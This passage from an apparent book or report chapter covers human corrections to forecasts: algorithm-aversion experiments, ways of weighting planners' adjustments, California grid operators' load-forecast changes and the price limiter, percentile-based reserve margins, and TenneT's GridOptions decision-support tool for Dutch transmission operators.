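People who can correct software may also stop using it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. Some participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and others ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. A statistical model had the same information. In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the model's results, a human forecaster's results, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was the participant in every experiment except the last, which used another person.

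The model was better every time, with human errors 15 to 29 per cent larger in the student task and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often. *Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching page that reruns the data from the largest experiment, shows that 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform (57 per cent) chose it, compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43 per cent). Seeing their own, larger errors didn't make people noticeably less likely to choose their own forecasts.

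In the largest experiment, the researchers repeated the previous one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. It confirmed the overall effect. The effect was less consistent among people who had watched the model beat them, reaching statistical significance in the larger experiment but not in the smaller one. The teaching page confirms the arithmetic but adds no data from new participants.

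Other research casts doubt on a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Two large reviews suggest why findings conflict. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combines 442 effect sizes, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise avoid it. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. This aversion had almost vanished in the most recent years, and effects were smaller in more realistic studies. These were consumers' reactions to many kinds of AI, so they are only loosely relevant to a planner who has just seen a forecast fail.

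Some of the aversion may come from a belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. In seven pre-registered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice because they assume this, often wrongly, and that pointing out that algorithms can learn reduced the aversion. Designers should tell users that an algorithm learns only if it does, since some people in the British tariff trial already believed wrongly that their agent was learning.

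### A little control goes a long way

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran a second set of experiments to look for a way to reduce this aversion. They asked people to predict high-school students' percentile scores in a mathematics test, and told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. In the second experiment, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could make no changes, and 71 per cent did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Tighter limits made almost no difference, with 71 per cent choosing the model at a limit of 5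 percentiles and 68 per cent at a limit of 2.

People who could change the model's forecasts did better because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved it. The third experiment, with 818 people, shows this most clearly, since participants couldn't choose their method in the first round. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts made significantly smaller errors than those who could change them freely. Those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles fell in between, and did about as well as the model. They were also as satisfied as those who could make any change, and both groups were more satisfied than those who could make none.

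Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the main result with another task. In a further study, letting people change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 per cent, so the effect wasn't specific to software. The participants were students and online workers who had no information beyond what the model used. The researchers say that tight limits may do harm when forecasters have important extra information, and that a study of professionals would be especially useful.

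### Free changes, limits and formulas

The earlier example illustrates that caveat. The software forecasts 100 and the planner wants 120. The company could accept the 120, limit the change to 5 units, or average the two figures. The table shows the value added by each option if sales are 108, and if a successful promotion takes them to 150.

| Design | Final forecast | Value added, sales of 108 | Value added, sales of 150 |
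|---|---|---|---|
| Free change | 120 | −4 | +20 |
| Change limited to 5 | 105 | +5 | +5 |
| Average of the two | 110 | +6 | +10 |

A limit on the size of corrections protects against overreaction but discards most of what a well-informed planner knows. It suits forecasts where people rarely have extra information. A company could set a wide limit for products with a promotion and a narrow one for the rest.

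In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch proposed averaging the model's and the manager's forecasts with equal weight when the two are made separately. Averaging works because their errors partly cancel. If each forecast has a typical error of 10 (as a standard deviation) and the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of about 7.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 9.5, hardly better than either forecast alone. If the manager's typical error is 20, the average has a typical error of 11.2 even when the errors are unrelated, which is worse than the model alone.

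Showing people the model's forecast first makes their errors more like the model's. In the first of the 2016 experiments, forecasts by people who hadn't seen the model's differed from it by 18.7 percentiles on average, compared with 8.2 for people who saw it first and could change it freely. A system meant to get a second opinion should therefore collect the person's estimate before displaying its own. Seeing the model's forecast first did help weak forecasters, though, because it prevented very large errors.

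Once the planner has seen the forecast, averaging only halves the correction. A company can do better by estimating from past records how much each correction deserves to count. Fildes and colleagues fitted

forecast = λ₁ × software forecast + λ₂ × correction

with separate weights for upward and downward corrections. Halving every correction is the special case where λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5. On later data that they had kept out of the fitting, the median errors were as follows.

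| Corrections | Software | Planner's final forecast | Halved correction | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0 | 21.7 | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 18.4 |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1 | 41.8 | 31.1 | 21.1 |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 11.8 |

Fitted weights helped the retailer a great deal and the manufacturers much less, because the manufacturers' planners were already making downward corrections of about the right size. Halving hurt the retailer's downward corrections, which already tended to be too small. Planners may also find out about any such formula, and someone who knows that the software halves every correction can ask for +40 to get +20, or stop putting in the effort.

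Planners who must give a reason for a correction can still enter any number. Three of the four companies had a "notes" field for reasons, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their own past corrections from it. Fildes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having planners pick a reason from a standard list, which might also discourage small changes made on a hunch.

A manager shouldn't judge corrections by how convincing their reasons sound. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined the reasons people wrote for their forecasts in forecasting tournaments. Readers' ratings of the reasons correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. Longer explanations got better ratings, but in the statistical model they were associated with slightly lower accuracy. Reasons are more useful for sorting corrections afterwards, when the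 company can check whether those marked "promotion" or those marked "customer told us" turned out better.

### Why the original, the change and the reason belong in separate fields

Many simple forecasting programs use exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (sales − old forecast)

Suppose the smoothing weight α is 0.3, the forecast was 100, and a promotion pushed sales to 150. The next forecast is 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 115, even though the promotion is over. If the planner recorded "promotion" as the reason for a correction, the program can exclude that month, or engineers can use it to estimate how promotions affect sales. Without the reason, the planner has to notice that the next month's forecast is too high and lower it.

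Losing the original forecast causes a different error. If a program always forecasts sales 10 units too low and a planner always adds 10, the final forecasts are perfect, so a log of final forecasts and sales shows nothing to fix. If engineers later replace the program with an accurate one and the planner keeps adding 10, every final forecast will be 10 units too high. A log that also includes the original forecasts shows the program's error before the change and the planner's after it.

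*Phorecaster365* keeps four versions of each forecast: the baseline, the machine's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the published one. The paper warns against using these records to rank the people who make corrections, because the hardest cases may go to the best people. Their corrections may then have the largest errors even if nobody else would have done better. A fair comparison has to account for how hard the cases were, how far ahead the forecasts were made, and how the company chose which forecasts to review.

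The record should also show when a planner looked at a forecast and left it alone, because an unchanged figure could mean that the planner accepted it or never looked at it. At the manufacturers, the unchanged forecasts had a mean error of 60.5 per cent, while repeating the previous month's sales would have given 37.5 per cent. The unchanged forecasts had the lower median error, so the high mean came from a limited number of forecasts that somebody should have changed.

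*JudgeCast* (2026) describes software that uses a fuller record of past corrections, including the size of each one and the reason for it. A language model first judges the circumstances of the period to be forecast, then reads past cases with the same pattern and chooses the size of a correction. The system stores sizes relative to how much the series normally varies. A correction of 20 for a product whose sales typically vary by 10 is stored as 2, which would correspond to a correction of 200 for a product whose sales vary by 100. A company could keep its human planners' corrections in the same form.

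### Do people still add accuracy?

In some recent work, software also makes the corrections. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that revises a statistical forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. The paper presents this approach as a way to address the bias, overreaction and missing documentation of manual changes. If the agent can read the promotion calendar and the weather report, planners lose the information advantage behind many of their good corrections.

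There is much less evidence on people who correct such systems, or modern machine-learning forecasts, than on people who correct simple extrapolation. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a few studies. In one, a large field experiment in retail, human input improved accuracy in more stable markets and over long horizons. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to help most when conditions are changing fast. Another study found that the lowest forecast error didn't necessarily produce the best business results, so a person's correction can be worth making even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

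People can still make forecasts more accurate, but only if they know something the software doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had only the model's data, and they made its forecasts worse when they could change them freely. The manufacturers' planners had news from customers and sales staff, and their downward corrections helped. The same planners might not improve a forecast that already includes this news. A company can check by storing the original and corrected forecasts and recalculating the value added whenever it changes the model.

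## California grid operators who change the load forecast

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid and the wholesale markets that supply it. Its control-room operators routinely raise or lower the demand forecast by hand, which CAISO calls imbalance conformance. Their corrected forecast goes straight into software that sends instructions to power plants and sets prices, often within minutes, whereas a demand planner's corrected forecast goes to colleagues who decide what to make or stock.

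### From a forecast to instructions

The control agent is an optimiser that searches for the cheapest set of instructions that meets demand, given the prices at which power plants and batteries offer electricity, the limits of the transmission lines and how fast each plant can change its output.

CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Enhance Detail on Load Forecast Conformance* (2018), a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes how CAISO schedules power plants. The day before delivery, software matches bids from buyers and sellers. In a second step, called residual unit commitment, CAISO compares the result with its own demand forecast and books more plants if the bids have not scheduled enough. On the day of delivery, an hour-ahead run, a 15-minute market and a 5-minute market refine the plan.

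The optimiser in California's real-time electricity market treats the load forecast as demand it has to meet, because nobody submits bids to buy electricity for the state's homes and businesses. To change the forecast, an operator enters an adjustment in megawatts before a run starts. Software adds this to the automatic forecast and spreads the adjustment across the grid in preset proportions.

In a hypothetical interval, the forecast is 30,000 megawatts and plants have offered 30,100 megawatts at $40 per megawatt-hour or less. The next offers cost $55. If nobody changes the forecast, the price is $40. If an operator adds 300 megawatts to it, the optimiser has to accept some of the more expensive offers, and the price rises to $55.

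Operators can also order a plant directly after the optimiser has run, which CAISO calls an exceptional dispatch. When there is time, CAISO prefers them to change the forecast instead, because the optimiser can then select the cheapest plants and keep power flows within the transmission lines' limits.

### What the operators are correcting

Some of the problems operators correct are unrelated to demand. Wind and solar farms produce more or less power than forecast, and a power station may be down before anyone has recorded the outage. Operators have no time to enter each problem separately, so they combine them into one figure and add it to the load forecast.

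If a 200-megawatt plant fails while the optimiser still includes it in the schedule, an operator can add 200 megawatts to the demand forecast to make the optimiser schedule a replacement. If the original forecast was right, the new one is 200 megawatts too high, and the usual measure of value added would count the change as a large mistake, even though the grid would have been 200 megawatts short without it.

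Operators also round up. In an example from the filing, four problems require a change of 538 megawatts: 137 for demand, 126 for renewables, 75 for an existing imbalance and 200 for a failed plant. The operator estimates them at 150, 150, 100 and 200, and enters the total, 600 megawatts.

Operators also add megawatts to have spare capacity. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), they change forecasts partly to create "additional unloaded ramping capacity", which means having plants that are already running but can still increase their output. Like the safety margins in the retailer's sales forecasts, such a change can't be judged by accuracy alone.

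The operators' log doesn't separate these purposes well. A proposal attached to the 2018 filing reports that the reason for about 60 per cent of the changes in the 5-minute market in 2017 was "undefined". The filing's covering letter, written nine months later, attributes most of that year's real-time changes to deviations in demand and in plants' output. The difference could come from relabelling or from counting different markets. Operators also choose only the main reason, although several often apply. Separate entries for the expected error and the margin would let CAISO check how often the grid needed the margin.

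### How large the changes are

CAISO's internal Department of Market Monitoring publishes the size of the changes. From 2017, the changes grew sharply in the hours when demand for power from sources other than wind and solar climbs fastest. In the evening, this happens as the sun sets and people come home. CAISO's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) shows a recent decline. The table gives the highest hourly averages in the evening from the two reports. The figures for earlier periods are calculated from the differences that the department reports.

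| Period | Hour-ahead and 15-minute markets (MW) | 5-minute market (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | About 1,800 | Similar to 2025 |
| 2025 | About 1,400 | About 430 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 1,400 | About 550 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Just over 1,000 | About 375 |

The 970-megawatt gap between the two columns for 2025 suggests that operators added much of that amount as a margin, early enough for the optimiser to start extra plants, and then removed it so that the plants would not all run at full output. An operator who believed that the forecast was 1,400 megawatts too low would presumably still want most of that correction in the 5-minute market, but only 430 megawatts remained there. The monitor doesn't make this calculation, and some of the difference could come from problems that resolved themselves between the runs.

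Operators of other grids in the western United States and Canada take part in the same real-time market and can change their own forecasts. Nearly all of them make larger changes in the 5-minute market than in the 15-minute one, the opposite of CAISO's pattern. The monitor calls CAISO an outlier for the size and frequency of its changes in the 15-minute market.

Some changes were much larger than the averages. In the middle of the day on 14 and 15 March 2025, operators added 2,500 megawatts or more to the forecast when plants were deviating from their instructions and solar output was unusually low. Most of the exceptional evening changes came during a record heatwave in late May.

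### The effect on prices

Operators add more to forecast demand in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute market, which pushes evening prices higher in the 15-minute market. The monitor reports this effect in both publications but doesn't quantify it when discussing the changes. The effect appears only at certain hours. Over all of 2025, prices across the western market averaged slightly lower in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute market, at about $34 per megawatt-hour compared with $35.

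In a hypothetical hour, plants sell an extra 970 megawatts in the 15-minute market at $50 per megawatt-hour. The 5-minute market then needs 970 megawatts less, so the plants buy back their commitment at $45. They keep $5 for every megawatt-hour they did not produce, or $4,850 in all. Consumers have paid for plants to be ready, but the payment depends on the difference between the two prices, not on what that readiness is worth.

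The higher price also applies to other power bought in the same run, so the full cost could be much larger. To estimate it, the monitor would have to rerun the market without the operators' changes and allow for any shortages they prevented.

The monitor does report payments to plants whose market income doesn't cover the costs in their bids. In 2025, such payments linked to residual unit commitment came to about $47.4 million, $19.9 million more than in 2024. The total includes such payments to any plant booked in that step, whether or not an operator's change to the load forecast was the reason.

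### When a change creates a shortage on paper

Power plants need time to increase their output. In an example from CAISO's filing, the grid is 500 megawatts out of balance. Reliability rules give the operator 30 minutes to correct this, so the extra power could arrive gradually over several 5-minute runs. But the operator has no quick way to work out how much the plants can add in each run, so they enter all 500 megawatts at once.

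If the plants can add only 350 megawatts in the next five minutes, the optimiser will be 150 megawatts short and can find a solution only by dropping the requirement that supply equal demand. The price then jumps to a preset penalty, which was $1,000 per megawatt-hour at the time of the filing. Such a price is meant to signal that electricity is scarce, but here the only cause would be that an operator had entered a large forecast change all at once.

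In 2012, CAISO introduced a limiter to prevent these false signals. When the optimiser finds a shortage, the limiter tests whether the operator's change caused it. If so, the limiter reduces the change to what the plants can deliver, 350 megawatts in this case, and the plants' offers set the price. The instructions to the plants should be much the same with or without the limiter, since the plants are already increasing output as fast as they can. The limiter acts only when a shortage or surplus appears, unlike the governor on the campus manager's command, which restricts every request.

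### Two rules for assigning the blame

The first rule looked at a single interval. If S is the shortage and L is the operator's change, both in megawatts, the limiter acted when

S > 0 and L > S

In other words, any upward change larger than the shortage took the blame. The revised rule, which CAISO proposed in the 2018 filing, also considers the previous interval. It calculates

C_now = (S_now − S_before) − (L_now − L_before) + max(0, C_before)

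and acts if C_now is below zero. When there is no shortage, C returns to zero. If a shortage has just appeared, C is the part of it that would have remained if the operator had not altered the change since the previous interval. A mirror image of each rule deals with surpluses.

The filing includes three cases in which the rules disagree. None of them had a shortage in the interval before.

| Operator's change (MW) | Shortage now (MW) | First rule | Revised rule |
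|---|---|---|---|
| From −350 to −100 | 80 | Penalty price stands, because the change is negative | 80 − 250 = −170, so the limiter acts |
| From +100 to +250 | 200 | 250 is more than 200, so the limiter acts | 200 − 150 = 50, so the penalty price stands |
| +350 in both intervals | 40 | 350 is more than 40, so the limiter acts | 40 − 0 = 40, so the penalty price stands |

In the first case, the operator was still lowering the forecast, but by 250 megawatts less than before. The plants could not keep up with the resulting sudden rise in the forecast, and the first rule did not detect it. In the second case, the operator added 150 megawatts to the forecast and the grid fell 200 megawatts short, so it would have been 50 megawatts short without that change.

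The third case was probably the most important, because operators tend to leave a change in place. In 2017, 80 per cent of the 5-minute intervals with a change had the same change as the interval before. Under the first rule, an operator who left a 400-megawatt change in the forecast all evening would have hidden the price signal of every shortage smaller than that, whatever its cause.

The last term of the revised formula carries over an earlier value. In the second case, suppose that the shortage eases from 200 to 180 megawatts while the operator's change stays at 250. Without the last term, C would be −20, and the limiter would wrongly attribute the shortage to the operator. With it, C is −20 + 50 = 30, and the penalty price stays in place.

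The memory works less well for shortages that the operator did cause. If the shortage of 80 megawatts in the first case continues and the operator changes nothing, C is zero, which the formula doesn't cover. If the shortage grows to 90, C is 10 and the penalty price applies, although most of the shortage still comes from the operator's earlier step. According to the filing, the revised limiter should keep acting when such a shortage persists, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

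FERC approved the tariff changes, according to RTO Insider's *FERC OKs CAISO ‘Load Conformance’ Practices*.

### Objections from the market

Powerex, which trades power from British Columbia's hydroelectric system, questioned how heavily CAISO relied on manual changes. During the consultation, it cited data in which CAISO's daily changes roughly doubled between 2016 and 2017. It also pointed out that CAISO changed its forecast more often than most other grids in the western market.

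CAISO replied that the comparison was unfair because other grids can keep some plants outside the market and give them orders directly, so they have less need to change the forecast. CAISO also had more than 17,000 megawatts of wind and solar power, whose output is hard to predict. Its changes averaged only 1 to 2 per cent of demand, much like those elsewhere. In the filing, it added that the changes had shrunk by nearly 40 per cent between 2017 and 2018.

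These replies explain why CAISO's operators might change the forecast often, but not why the changes were frequently and persistently upward, as the monitor had reported. If operators were only correcting random errors, upward and downward changes should roughly balance. Persistent upward changes suggest a biased forecast, a market that buys too little spare capacity, or excessive caution. Several companies asked for a formal inquiry into the causes, but CAISO declined, saying that its existing procedures could deal with them.

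Companies disagreed about the limiter. One, which the covering letter doesn't name, wanted CAISO to stop using it by autumn 2020 because it could hide real shortages. Another wanted to keep it and feared the revised rule would let brief price spikes through more often. The utility Southern California Edison asked for a two-step version, which CAISO said would act more often.

CAISO conceded that it was impossible to tell when the limiter acted correctly. The limiter uses only the size of a change. If a power station fails and an operator adds 200 megawatts to the forecast to replace its output, any resulting shortage is real, but the figures look the same as when an operator adds 200 megawatts out of caution. CAISO therefore said it intended to switch the limiter off after about two years. By then, operators were to have a display of how quickly the plants could increase output and a tool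 that suggested the size of each change. The proposal also raised the possibility of feeding the tool's suggestions directly into the market.

The monitor asked how the memory would work and what would happen if data were missing. It also found that the choice of rule had made no significant difference to prices in 2017. CAISO explained that customers offering demand response asked for about $950 per megawatt-hour, so the price fell only from $1,000 to about $950 when the limiter acted. The monitor warned, and CAISO agreed, that this would change under a new federal rule on price caps, because the penalty would rise to $2,000. With the same offers, the limiter would then lower the price by about $1,050 per megawatt-hour instead of about $50.

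### Choosing a percentile instead of megawatts

CAISO now calculates some of its safety margins with mosaic quantile regression, a statistical method that estimates how far net load (demand minus wind and solar output) could exceed its forecast. The method estimates a chosen percentile of the forecast error, so a margin set at the 97.5th percentile should be large enough 97.5 per cent of the time. A margin based on the average error would leave the grid short about half the time.

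It does this by penalising errors unevenly. At the 97.5th percentile, a margin one megawatt too small counts 39 times as much as a margin one megawatt too large. At the 75th percentile it counts three times as much, and at the 50th the two errors count equally. Choosing a percentile therefore means deciding how much worse a shortage is than unused capacity.

The "mosaic" is a single variable, M, that combines separate regressions for demand, solar and wind. The margin for a given hour is then

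margin = a + b·M + c·M²

where a, b and c come from past errors at the same hour, in a sample of 180 days. If M says nothing about the size of the errors, b and c should be close to zero. The margin is then roughly the chosen percentile of past errors, which is what an older approach, the histogram method, uses directly.

CAISO's annual report describes a procedure for residual unit commitment in which staff choose a percentile for the next day and the hours it applies to, and a regression calculates how many megawatts to add. Staff use the 50th percentile on days of moderate uncertainty, and the 75th or 97.5th for high demand, uncertain forecasts or extreme conditions. On quiet days they can use the 25th percentile or add nothing.

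The monitor had no record of the percentiles chosen in 2025, so it estimated them from the sizes of the margins.

| Percentile | Hours covered | Days | Average margin (MW) | Intervals in which it was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | About 16 | 15 | 2,732 | 98% |
| 75th | About 16 | 41 | 1,558 | 89% |
| 50th | About 16 | 71 | 1,052 | 79% |
| 50th | About 6, morning and evening | 48 | 1,538 | 81% |
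| No margin | None | About 190 | 0 | Not applicable |

CAISO used the highest target on only 4 per cent of days and added nothing on 52 per cent. The procedure lets staff choose, so these figures are not evidence that they disobeyed the method.

### How well the method works

A margin at the 50th percentile covered the error about 80 per cent of the time, when it should have done so only half the time. The main reason is that the regression predicts the largest of the four 15-minute errors in each hour, while the monitor counts each error separately. If the four errors were independent, a margin that covered the largest error half the time would cover 84 per cent of single errors, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. Errors within an hour are usually similar, so the real figure should be lower. It was 74 per cent in the monitor's simulation of all hours.

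The regression for the 50th percentile produced a margin of about 700 megawatts, far more than the −150 megawatts that, according to the monitor, would have covered half of the errors.

At the 97.5th percentile, the day-ahead regression has too little data. It has one observation a day, and 2.5 per cent of 180 observations is four or five. The monitor found a statistically significant relationship in only 1 per cent of these regressions. The method's most cautious setting therefore gives staff almost no information about whether tomorrow will be unusual.

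CAISO also uses the method in real time to decide how much of the flexible ramping product to buy, through which it pays plants to keep room to change their output. The method has more data there but improves little on the histogram method. For upward errors in the 15-minute market, its requirement averaged 1,729 megawatts and covered 96.7 per cent of errors, while the histogram method would have required an average of 1,907 megawatts and covered 97.4 per cent. The target was 97.5 per cent. The mosaic variable was statistically significant in 31 per cent of intervals. The monitor counted an interval as significant if either of two coefficients passed a test at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone could produce a figure between 10 and 20 per cent.

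A third use is a test before each hour, in which every grid in the western market has to show that it has enough flexible capacity. The test's design is flawed because its regression learns from forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, while the test uses forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead, which tend to be less accurate. The margins covered only 88 to 92 per cent of errors instead of the intended 95.

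A margin based on a percentile of forecast errors does not cover the rarest events. In 2025, the 97.5th percentile of day-ahead errors was about 2,600 megawatts, but the largest error was 6,500 megawatts. An operator who sees a storm coming can prepare for an error that large, but the regression uses only forecasts and past errors. This is a good reason to let operators add to a statistical margin on exceptional days, but a weak reason to add 1,000 megawatts on an average evening.

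Since May 2026, CAISO has had a market product, called imbalance reserve, for the same day-ahead uncertainty. It initially covers the 90th percentile of uncertainty, and CAISO will consider the 97.5th for every hour of every day. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May Report* (2026) records the launch of a wider day-ahead market and related improvements on 1 May. In 2018, CAISO had expected to finish its day-ahead improvements, including a flexible reserve, by the end of 2021.

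The monitor argues that this could be far too much, because staff chose the 97.5th percentile on so few days in 2025. Its main point holds, since staff added no margin on more than half of the days. But the comparison is slightly unfair to CAISO, because the margins labelled "50th percentile" actually covered about 80 per cent of errors.

### Why the evening changes have shrunk

The evening changes fell by about 400 megawatts in 2025, and the cause is uncertain. The monitor notes that CAISO has prioritized reducing manual adjustments of all kinds in recent years. That could explain the evening decline, but morning changes grew over the same period, to about 770 megawatts.

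Staff chose each percentile for the statistical margins about as often in 2025 as in 2024, so they don't seem to have replaced evening changes with larger day-ahead margins either. Operators also didn't simply switch to direct orders, known as exceptional dispatches. Energy from these orders rose from 0.34 to 0.41 per cent of demand, an increase of about 16 megawatts on an average load of roughly 23,000 megawatts. Much of the growth in the most expensive orders came from testing new plants.

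Batteries may have helped. Across the western market, their average output in the evening peaked at about 9,100 megawatts in 2025, up from 5,700 the year before. Batteries can change their output quickly, so an operator with more of them available needs fewer other plants on standby. They could also explain the difference between evening and morning if many are nearly empty by dawn, but the monitor doesn't test the idea.

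There is no sign that the smaller evening changes made the grid less reliable. The optimiser ran short of supply in about 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of intervals across the western market, less often than in 2024. However, 2025 also had fewer periods of tight supply, when a smaller margin would have mattered most.

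## Decision support in European transmission control rooms

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. For part of the Dutch grid, an optimiser called GridOptions proposes plans for relieving overloaded power lines, and a plan takes effect only if an operator chooses it. In California, by contrast, operators change one input to an optimiser, which then sends instructions straight to power plants.

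### Congestion and its remedies

A power line heats up as it carries more current, so every line has a thermal limit. Congestion occurs when the grid can't carry the available power within these limits. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects automatically and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. A series of these failures can black out a region. Operators therefore check that every line is within its limit and would stay within it if any single piece of equipment failed. Engineers call this second standard N-1.

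*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with TenneT, lists the main remedies. Operators can reroute power by changing the connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing. They can also make wind and solar farms cut their output, or order redispatch, an expensive measure in which some power plants produce less and others elsewhere produce more.

Suppose solar parks deliver 150 megawatts to a substation, from which two lines lead to a city. Each line can carry 90 megawatts. Line A has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of line B, so it carries 100 megawatts, which overloads it, while line B carries 50. The substation has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines and solar parks connect, and a switch called a coupler joins them. The operator opens the coupler, which leaves line A with 80 megawatts of solar power on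 one busbar and line B with 70 on the other. Neither line is now overloaded, but a fault on line A would cut off all 80 megawatts on its busbar. GridOptions requires at least two lines on each busbar, so it would exclude this split.

Operators also have to decide when to act. In their 2020 proposal for a control-room assistant, Marot and colleagues describe an operator who sees two possible problems at 7:00 a.m. One could occur at 9:00, and the operator could still fix it afterwards in any of three ways, so it makes sense to wait for the 8:00 simulation, which may show that the problem has gone. The other could occur at 8:30 and has only one remedy, which the operator can start only within the next few minutes. If the operator starts it and the forecast turns out to be wrong, the remedy will have been unnecessary.

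### How GridOptions builds its plans

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the tool's first version, which covers nine substations in an area where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Operators check in the evening whether the next day's flows will be safe, and they can wait about an hour for advice. Each plan the tool suggests specifies the connections in all nine substations for every time step of the next day.

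The number of possible plans is enormous. Even if each substation had just one coupler, and no more than three could be open at once (a limit that the tool imposes), there would be 130 combinations for any hour and more than 10⁵⁰ sequences for a day. GridOptions narrows them down in five steps:

1. It calculates the flows for every allowed combination and time step, with and without equipment failures, using a simplified model of the grid.
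2. It keeps combinations that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day, and makes sure that there are several for each time step.
3. It searches for the best sequences of these combinations.
4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 representatives.
5. It recalculates those with a full model, in the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses, and sends the results to a dashboard.

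The search for the best sequences has five objectives, which the tool combines into a single cost:

cost = w₁ × normal loading + w₂ × loading after a failure + w₃ × switching times + w₄ × open couplers + w₅ × connection changes

It then finds the sequence with the lowest total cost for the day, much as a route planner finds the shortest road.

The weights determine which plan is best. Suppose a failure would load the busiest line to 98 per cent of its limit in every hour if operators leave the connections alone, but to 90 per cent if they make four connection changes. If w₂ is 1 and the other weights except w₅ are zero, the totals over 24 hours are 23.52 without the changes and 21.6 + 4 × w₅ with them. The plan with the changes has the lower total if w₅ is below 0.48. GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random, so both plans can reach the operator, and nobody has to decide beforehand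 how many changes a less heavily loaded line is worth.

This is also why the tool doesn't rank the plans in a single order. Among plans that use the same substations, it keeps the best plan for each objective, the best on average and several with few switching times. Operators sort and filter these in a table that shows, for each time step, the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The table also includes the plan of keeping every coupler closed all day, which operators prefer whenever it is safe. On one example day, that plan would have left the grid, for several hours, unable to withstand a failure. Switching two substations in the morning solved the problem in all but one time step.

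Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often lower the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. They also report that these plans are significantly better than the ones operators often consider, but give no figures for this.

The first deployment of GridOptions uses a fixed shortlist of plans, which the tool tests each evening against the next day's forecast. Generating new plans every evening would have taken too long, and operators would have had to study them before they could use them. The developers drew up the shortlist by running the search on many past days, and planned to revise it with the operators about once a month. The best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list, but operators get to know the plans they are choosing from. Research on the search itself has continued. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission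 Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents one method that enumerates the possibilities exactly and another that looks for good plans by trial and selection.

### From the forecast to the switch

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) records how operators use GridOptions. An operator chooses the day and forecast version, then looks at the plan with all couplers closed. If some hours are congested, the operator opens a detailed table to see which lines would overload and by how much. The operator then adds the proposed plans to the overview, picks a promising one, checks its line loadings and opens a drawing of each substation to see which switches to move.

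GridOptions does not carry out the plan, so a mistaken click in the tool changes nothing on the grid. Operators arrange the work with colleagues in the control room, at substations or at other companies, and give switching instructions by telephone.

Operators took part throughout development and asked for several of these views. They wanted the substation drawings to look like those in their existing control system, and the tool to mark equipment that nobody can switch remotely. The developers also used the operators' plans as a benchmark for new ones.

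All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the 2025 evaluation. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust in AI tools. Four completed every task without help, two only had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Three also took part in a second session, where they worked freely on a few larger tasks and then rated workload and usability.

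| Measure | Operators | Score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI support | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

The usability and workload scores are weak evidence. They come from three people, and the researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the scores. The sessions were also calm, and the researchers note that a more stressful situation might give different results.

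None of the tasks included a poor recommendation, so the evaluation doesn't show whether operators would notice one. The developers argue that comparing evidence for several options protects people from relying on the tool too much or too little. This is plausible, but testing it would require controlled experiments on reliance. The evaluation also didn't compare operators' decisions with and without GridOptions, so it can't show that the tool improves those decisions.

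### A ranked list that the operator tests

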